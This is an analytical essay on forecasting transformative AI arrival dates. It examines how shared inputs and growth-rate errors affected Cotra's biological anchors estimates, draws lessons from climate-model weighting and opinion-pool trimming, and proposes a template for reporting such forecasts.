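The four anchors that use Cotra's training formula also share its structure, so a discovery that makes training more efficient can raise all four estimates. The formula assumes that training data grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, an exponent Cotra took from measurements of language models available in 2020. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, which makes the exponent 1.

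If both versions of the formula agree for a model with 1e11 parameters, about the size of GPT-3, then changing the exponent to 1 adds 0.7 OOMs to each network anchor and subtracts 0.4 OOMs from the genome anchor, which has fewer parameters than GPT-3. The mean rises by 0.5 OOMs, or roughly half a year of growth at the recent rate.

DeepMind found that smaller models trained on more data reached the same performance with less compute, which should bring transformative AI closer. Cotra's method gives the opposite result because it sets the size of the model from the brain and then calculates how much data a model of that size needs. The blogger Nostalgebraist described this as a model that always requires a system trained with enough compute, however good the systems trained with less become. Changing the formula's inputs would not reveal this problem, because it lies in what the formula holds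 constant.

### The growth rate behind every date

The largest error in Cotra's forecast date came from underestimating the growth of effective compute, which she and Davidson expected to be 3.6-fold a year but was actually 10.7-fold. According to Astral Codex Ten, they expected algorithmic efficiency to grow 1.3-fold a year, and it grew threefold. Their forecast therefore implied that computation would grow about 2.8-fold a year, and it grew 3.6-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three quarters of the underestimate.

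Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They rebuilt six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the best-known classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra used a longer halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, reasoning that large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, while nobody can measure progress on a transformative model that doesn't exist.

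Cotra's adjustment to the study's rate explains less of her error than the study itself does. She expected algorithmic progress of about 0.11 OOMs a year, the study measured 0.23, and the actual rate was 0.48, so using the study's rate unchanged would have closed only about 30% of the gap. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

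This error affected every anchor in the same direction. At the expected rate, a developer would reach the mean of the six anchors in about 2041, ten years later than at the actual rate. At that slower rate, none of the deletions in the earlier table changed the date by as much as four years.

Cotra also capped the total gain from algorithms, so a forecaster who corrects the rate has to reconsider the caps too. She allowed 2 OOMs for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 3 for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, 4 for the long-horizon anchor and 5 for the evolution anchor. At a threefold gain a year, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors would have reached their caps in 2024 and the medium-horizon anchor in 2026.

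Alexander credits the measured growth rates for the 2030 date that John Crox got from Davidson's model in 2025. But Crox made two changes, and the growth rates had the smaller effect:

| Inputs changed | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

To revise the requirement, Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024, with about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute, could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development tasks. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute than automating 1% of them. That brings the requirement for full automation to about 2e32 FLOP, almost 4 OOMs below Davidson's 1e36. Crox then allowed for slower growth after 2025 and worked out three scenarios with dates from 2026 to 2035, averaging 2030.

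The recalculation therefore supports the biological anchors less strongly than Alexander suggests, because it replaced the requirement that Davidson had taken from them. It also introduced a new judgement about the share of tasks that AI could already automate, which affects everything after it. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible.

### Forecasters who lean the same way

People can share errors as well as inputs. One reason Cotra moved her forecast from 2050 to 2040 in 2022 was that AI had improved on some benchmarks notably faster than forecasters had predicted. Most of the surprise came from two of the four benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge. If the forecasters' errors had been independent, the pessimistic and optimistic ones would have offset each other, and the combined forecast should have been close.

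A panel's published margin of error usually leaves out errors that all its members share. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants forecast some of the inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar compared the results with Cotra's values and described the most aggressive and most conservative estimates as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval for the median. Such an interval shows how much the median might vary between panels of similar people, but not whether all such people tend to err in the same direction.

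For example, suppose 100 panellists estimate a requirement and their errors have a standard deviation of 2 OOMs. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 0.2 OOMs. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the typical error is 1.1 OOMs, more than five times as large. The panellists' answers would be slightly closer together in the second case, because the shared part of the error moves them all in the same direction.

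Forecasters may also adjust their inputs until the result looks reasonable. Daniel Kokotajlo has described changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought right and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters are starting from an intuition and choosing inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that intuition still plays a central role.

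If the critic is right, forecasters who talk to each other will arrive at similar dates whatever model they use, and correcting one input will lead them to change another. This is hard to test. Forecasters can limit this effect by settling each input before calculating the date, and by having people who haven't seen the result choose the values.

### What climate scientists do about related models

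Climate scientists have studied shared errors in more detail because their models share computer code. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects simulations from research groups around the world, and many people simply average them. Brunner (2021) explains that the collection was never meant to contain only independent models. Some groups developed their model from another group's, and some models differ from each other only in one component or in resolution. Researchers who traced the code of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, sorted them into 12 main families.

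Related models can distort an average when their results are also unusual. Several climate models in the latest generation, CMIP6, project more warming than most earlier models did. Climate sensitivities in CMIP6, meaning the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles, form two clusters, and large families of related models add weight to the higher one. The plain average therefore counts some of the hottest models more than once.

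To correct this, Brunner calculates weights from two distances. D is how far a model's simulation is from observations, and S is how far apart two models' simulations are. The weight of model i is proportional to

exp(−(D_i/σ_D)²) / (1 + sum over the other models j of exp(−(S_ij/σ_S)²))

The constant σ_D sets how quickly a model loses weight as its match with observations worsens, and σ_S sets how similar two models must be to count as related. An exact duplicate adds 1 to the denominator of a model's weight, which halves the weight.

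Suppose three nearly identical climate models each have a sensitivity of 5°C, and two unrelated models have sensitivities of 3°C and 2.8°C. The plain average is 4.2°C. Counting the three similar models as one gives 3.6°C. If D/σ_D is 1 for the similar models and 0.5 for the other two, the similar models also get less weight because they fit observations less well, and the average falls to 3.3°C.

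Researchers who weighted the CMIP6 models this way reported about 17% more skill than the unweighted models had. The weighting also lowered the projected warming under both a low-emissions and a high-emissions scenario.

Weighting by independence corrects only for counting one model several times. If all 12 families of climate models made the same mistake about clouds, their average would be wrong even if each family were weighted fairly. Only comparing the models with observations could reveal the mistake. That comparison isn't possible yet for estimates of the compute needed for advanced AI, because no one has observed the true amount.

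The method also works poorly for Cotra's anchors. If the four anchors that share her formula count as one family, with the same weight as the lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor, the mean exponent is 34.4, almost the same as before. A tenfold error in the brain figure would then move the mean by 0.9 OOMs instead of 1.5. But the evolution anchor would get a third of the weight, and hardly anyone thinks it is that likely. For rival hypotheses like these, it makes more sense to keep the original weights and examine the inputs the hypotheses share.

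### Tests that can find a shared error

The simplest test is to change one shared input at a time, recalculate every anchor that depends on it, and combine the anchors again. The range for each input should come from the evidence about that input, as Carlsmith's range does for the brain. Changing every input by the same factor of ten, as the table of shared inputs does, shows how sensitive the central estimate is but not how likely such an error is. Epoch AI's interactive version of the Direct Approach makes such tests easy because users can adjust investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement separately.

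Another test is to replace an input with a value from a different source. In 2020, Cotra had some alternatives for algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown had also looked at linear programming, a standard type of optimisation problem, where the time needed on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months. An older study of six fields, as the researcher Paul Christiano summarised it for her, gave halving times between 13 and 36 months. The table shows when a developer would reach the mean of the six anchors, assuming that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 1e23 FLOP in 2020, without caps.

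| Source for algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Year the mean is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Older study, slow end (halving in 36 months) | 1.3× | 2038 |
| Cotra's and Davidson's expectation | 1.3× | 2037 |
| Image classifiers (16 months) | 1.7× | 2035 |
| Linear programming (13 months) | 1.9× | 2034 |
| Epoch AI's later measurement | 3.0× | 2031 |

Replacing the source would have shown that this input could change the date by several years, but no source available in 2020 gave a rate as high as the one that followed. The alternatives also shared a weakness, since they measured progress on fixed, well-defined problems. A forecaster should ask whether a second source could be wrong for the same reason as the first.

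Someone combining the estimates can also test a shared input against systems that already exist. Cotra did this with the brain comparison, which implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what she saw. The test is weak because language models and mice do such different things, but the brain comparison could have failed it.

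Her test of the genome anchor was more demanding. If the size of the genome determined how much training a model needs, training a model with a mouse's brainpower to pick up new skills should have cost about $2.25 million. Various attempts to train such a model had failed, and she took this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

Finally, the forecaster can give each input a distribution instead of a fixed value. Marius Hobbhahn criticised Cotra's model as overconfident because it used single values for the fall in compute prices and the gain from algorithms. Alexander suspects that, with distributions, a formal test could have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive as early as the current median forecast.

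Suppose that in 2020 she had centred algorithmic progress on 0.2 OOMs a year, close to the image study's rate, and assumed that the true rate would typically be within a factor of two of that. Progress of 0.48 OOMs or more a year would then have had about a 10% chance, and the actual rate would have been surprising but within her range. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the mean of the anchors would have been within reach by about 2031 if progress were that fast, compared with 2035 at the central rate.

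The calculation has to keep shared inputs shared:

1. Draw one value for each shared input, such as the brain's FLOP/s and the rate of algorithmic progress.
2. Recalculate all the anchors with those same values.
3. Combine the anchors and find the date.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and record how much the date varies with each input.

If the forecaster draws a separate brain figure for each anchor instead of sharing one draw across them, the errors partly cancel and the central estimate looks more certain than it is. If the brain figure has a standard deviation of 1 OOM, this input alone gives the mean of the exponents a standard deviation of 0.8 OOMs with separate draws and 1.5 OOMs with one shared draw.

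These distributions cover only the inputs the forecaster included in the model. Cotra and Davidson both left out the length of training runs, which is one of the three factors in Epoch AI's measurement of how fast training compute has grown.

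## What removing extremes does to the range, and what to report

People who plan around a forecast often care less about its median date than about the chance that the technology arrives early. Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked Cotra which decisions depended on her forecast. She said Open Philanthropy cared most about whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, the organisation would put more money into AI risk and could bet on particular institutions and technical methods. If it could not plausibly arrive within 30 years, slower projects such as work with high-school students would look better.

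Cotra had also tried two rough tests. She gave all six anchors equal weight, then kept only the three network anchors, again with equal weights. In both tests, the chance of transformative AI within 30 years stayed about the same. She told Filan that equal weights gave quite different chances for the next five and ten years. She trusted the median most but was more interested in the early tail.

### Which anchors supply the early and the late probability

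Cotra's forecast was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. We can split these figures among the anchors by treating each anchor as a bell curve, with the same width as in the moving cut-off calculation (a standard deviation of 3.5 OOMs for the lifetime anchor and 4.5 for the others), and applying Cotra's original cut-off. She told Filan that the weight on "none of these" starts at 10% in 2020 and tapers to 3% by 2100. We assume that it falls evenly and that the anchors gain the weight it loses.

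The combined curve then reaches 8% at about 1e28 FLOP, 47% at 5e34 and 78% at 3e39, assuming 2020 algorithms. These amounts are inferred from her probabilities. The rough trend of 3.4 OOMs a decade gives larger amounts, and would imply a probability of about 16% before 2030.

| Anchor | Points of probability before 2030 | Before 2050 | Before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2.3 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
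| Short-horizon | 3.5 | 15.9 | 20.9 |
| Genome | 0.8 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| Medium-horizon | 1.7 | 15.7 | 28.0 |
| Long-horizon | 0.2 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| Evolution | 0.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Total, rounded | 8 | 47 | 78 |

The two lowest anchors have 28% of the anchors' weight but supply about 70% of the probability that transformative AI arrives before 2030. The two highest supply almost none of that probability, but they account for about 13 of the 22 percentage points of probability that it doesn't arrive this century. The calculation gives every anchor the same algorithmic progress. Cotra allowed more for the evolution anchor, which would add about 1.5 percentage points to that anchor's contribution to the probability of arrival before 2100.

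Removing anchors and scaling up the rest gives these forecasts:

| Anchors kept | Before 2030 | Before 2050 | Before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, Cotra's weights | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Without the two lowest | 4% | 36% | 72% |
| Without the two highest | 11% | 59% | 89% |
| Without lifetime and evolution | 7% | 50% | 83% |
| Only medium-horizon | 5% | 47% | 84% |
| All except medium-horizon | 10% | 47% | 75% |
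| All six, equal weights | 12% | 49% | 77% |
| The three networks, equal weights | 7% | 47% | 80% |

The fifth row corresponds to Alexander's claim. A forecaster who keeps only the medium-horizon anchor still gets a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2050, but her chance of it before 2030 falls by about two fifths, and her chance that it doesn't come this century falls from 22% to 16%. If she deletes only that anchor, the 2050 figure is still 47%, but both tails grow. The 2050 figure alone doesn't show these changes.

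The early tail keeps as much probability as it does after the deletion only because each anchor is so uncertain. If the medium-horizon curve were half as wide, it would give about 0.2% before 2030 instead of 5%, and nearly all of the early probability would depend on the deleted anchors.

### Why the early probability was too low

According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave a chance of under 10% to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. No deletion in the table would have corrected this, since the highest figure for 2030 is 12%. The growth rate matters far more. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 1e23 FLOP in 2020, it reaches about 2e33 in 2030, and the same six anchors give 37%, before any allowance for the large runs that have already failed to produce a transformative model.

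The extremes also matter more at that growth rate, because the compute available in 2030 falls where the combined curve is steep. The chance before 2030 is 26% without the two lowest anchors and 48% without the two highest.

Spending affects the early years in a similar way. Cotra changed inputs in her spreadsheet while Filan interviewed her. Raising the largest affordable training run from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the chance within five years from 3% to 10%. Doubling spending every year instead of every two and a half years increased the chance by 2036 from 20% to 25%.

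In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn objects that fixed values for key inputs made the range too narrow. This is easy to test on the early tail. Suppose the compute within reach in 2030 is equally likely to be 1.5 OOMs above or below the 1e28 FLOP that matches Cotra's forecast. The chance of advanced AI before 2030 then rises only from 8% to 9%. With 3 OOMs either way it rises to 12%, and the same spread in 2050 leaves the chance by then at about 47%.

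Hobbhahn was therefore right about the direction, but fixed values explain only part of the error. A forecaster who had put a modest range around the wrong growth rate would still have given early dates a low probability.

His own figures show how hard it is to make a range wide enough:

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model | about 2032 | about 2052 | about 2085 |
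| Hobbhahn's version of the model | about 2025 | about 2036 | about 2052 |
| Hobbhahn's personal view | about 2028 | about 2041 | about 2058 |

He widened his personal view to allow for the missing uncertainty, but its 10th and 75th percentiles are only 30 years apart, compared with 53 in Cotra's model. When compute grows faster, the same uncertainty about the requirement spans fewer years. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier, close to the bottom of his previous personal range.

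### Trimming from the outside and from the inside

Trimming can narrow or widen a combined distribution, depending on which estimates it removes. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014) studied two kinds in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*. Exterior trimming removes the forecasts with the lowest and highest means before taking the linear pool, while interior trimming removes the ones in the middle. Either can also be applied separately at each value of the quantity, by dropping the outermost or the middle probabilities that the forecasters give for that value.

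Suppose five forecasters estimate how much computation the brain does. Their medians are 1e13, 3e14, 1e15, 3e15 and 1e17 FLOP/s, and each distribution is a bell curve in the exponent with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. The pool is centred on 1e15 FLOP/s in every row of the table.

| Forecasters removed | Standard deviation of the pool (OOMs) | Chance of more than 1e17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 12% |
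| Lowest and highest | 1.1 | 3% |
| The middle one | 1.8 | 14% |
| The middle three | 2.2 | 25% |

Exterior trimming suits a linear pool that is too wide because the forecasters disagree. When the forecasters are individually overconfident and also agree with each other, the pool is still too narrow, and *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* recommends interior trimming. Trimmed pools could outperform the ordinary linear pool on probability forecasts from the US and European surveys of professional forecasters.

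A forecaster needs past ranges and outcomes to tell whether her pooled ranges are too wide or too narrow. If the pool's 80% ranges have contained the truth 95% of the time, she should trim the outside. If they have contained it 60% of the time, she should trim the inside. Estimates of the compute requirement have no such record. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, found that combining several people's intervals reduces their typical overconfidence. This is a reason to pool forecasters, but not to discard the ones who disagree.

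Exterior trimming doesn't suit Cotra's anchors, because they are rival hypotheses. The row without the lifetime and evolution anchors is an exterior trim. It lowers the chance before 2030 by about one percentage point and raises the chance before 2100 by five, without any evidence about either anchor.

### How wide the range should be

One reason to give a wide range is that well-informed people with the same evidence reach very different dates. A narrow range implies that most of them are wrong in a way the forecaster can see and they can't. A wide range also leads to better plans. Someone who reads "2050" may neglect the 8% chance before 2030, while someone worried about 2030 may give up a ten-year project that, on the same forecast, had a 92% chance of finishing in time.

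A range can also be too wide to help people make decisions. Cotra was uncertain between something like 10 years and 80. She told Filan that she did not think a flat distribution between one year and a thousand years was more accurate than hers.

The tails also depend on judgement more than the centre does. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* collects the figures Cotra thought she could defend:

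| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Her aggressive figure for 2036 is more than 20 times her conservative one, while the figures for 2100 differ by a factor of 1.5. A commenter on the post pointed out that she didn't intend these as a formal confidence interval, which is a reason not to average them.

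Her best guesses are slightly narrower than her model, which gave a 20% chance of advanced AI by 2036 and 78% by 2100. According to Epoch AI, she argued that the model overstates the chance by early dates because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could slow progress. She also argued that it understates the chance by late dates because researchers would have found other routes by then. Yet she told Filan that her overall distribution was somewhat wider than the model's. The bottlenecks turned out to matter less than the growth rate, so her adjustment at the early end was in the wrong direction.

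Any such model leaves out some uncertainty. Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that it is very easy to picture transformative AI taking much more or much less time for reasons the model doesn't cover, such as tasks that AI can't learn by trial and error or a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience. The forecaster should therefore label a range calculated from the anchors as conditional on the method.

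### A template for reporting the result

Readers tend to remember one number and forget its conditions. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share key graphics on social media. A fixed list of entries beside the number makes the conditions harder to overlook. The right-hand column gives these entries for the six anchors.

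| What to report | Entry for the six anchors |
|---|---|
| Quantity and reference year | FLOP to train one transformative model with 2020 algorithms |
| Estimates and weights | 1e28 (5%), 1e31 (20%), 3e33 (10%), 3e34 (30%), 1e38 (15%), 1e41 (10%); 10% on "none of these" |
| Centre and scale | Weighted mean of the exponents 34.55, or 3.5e34 FLOP; weighted median 3e34; both leave out "none of these" |
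| Range | 10th to 90th percentile of the linear pool, about 2e28 to 1e42 FLOP, using bell curves and leaving out "none of these"; with it included, the top of the range has no value |
| Chance by the dates that matter | 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050, 78% before 2100; without the two lowest or the two highest anchors, 4–11%, 36–59% and 72–89% |
| Largest shift from one deletion | +1.0 OOMs (short-horizon network) |
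| Shifts from one-sided deletions | −1.8 OOMs (two highest), +2.1 (three lowest) |
| Shift from deleting a family | +2.1 OOMs, and the median moves to 1e41 (four anchors that share the training formula) |
| Tenfold error in a shared input | Mean moves by 1.5 OOMs for the brain's computation, 1.5 for an AI's compute relative to a brain, 0.8 for training data, 0.6 for the number of parameters |
| Error in the growth rate | At 10.7-fold instead of 3.6-fold growth a year, a developer reaches the mean in about 2031 instead of 2041 |
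| Agreement or balance | The centre rests mainly on balance: a third of the weight lies within one OOM of the mean, and the higher and lower anchors pull on it by 1.3 OOMs each way |

The last entry should be a sentence, because a reader can't easily infer it from the others. The forecaster should also state how large a change she decided would matter, and whether she set that threshold before running the tests.

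A reader who meets an average without this information can ask for it:

- Do all the estimates refer to the same capability and to the algorithms of the same year?
- Did the forecaster average FLOP, exponents or dates, and how far apart are the answers?
- How many of the estimates trace back to the same source, and who declined to give one?
- Where does the centre go if only the high estimates are removed, and then only the low ones?
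- Which input do most of the estimates share, and what happens if it is wrong by a factor of ten?
- What is the chance by the date or budget I care about, and how much do the same tests change it?
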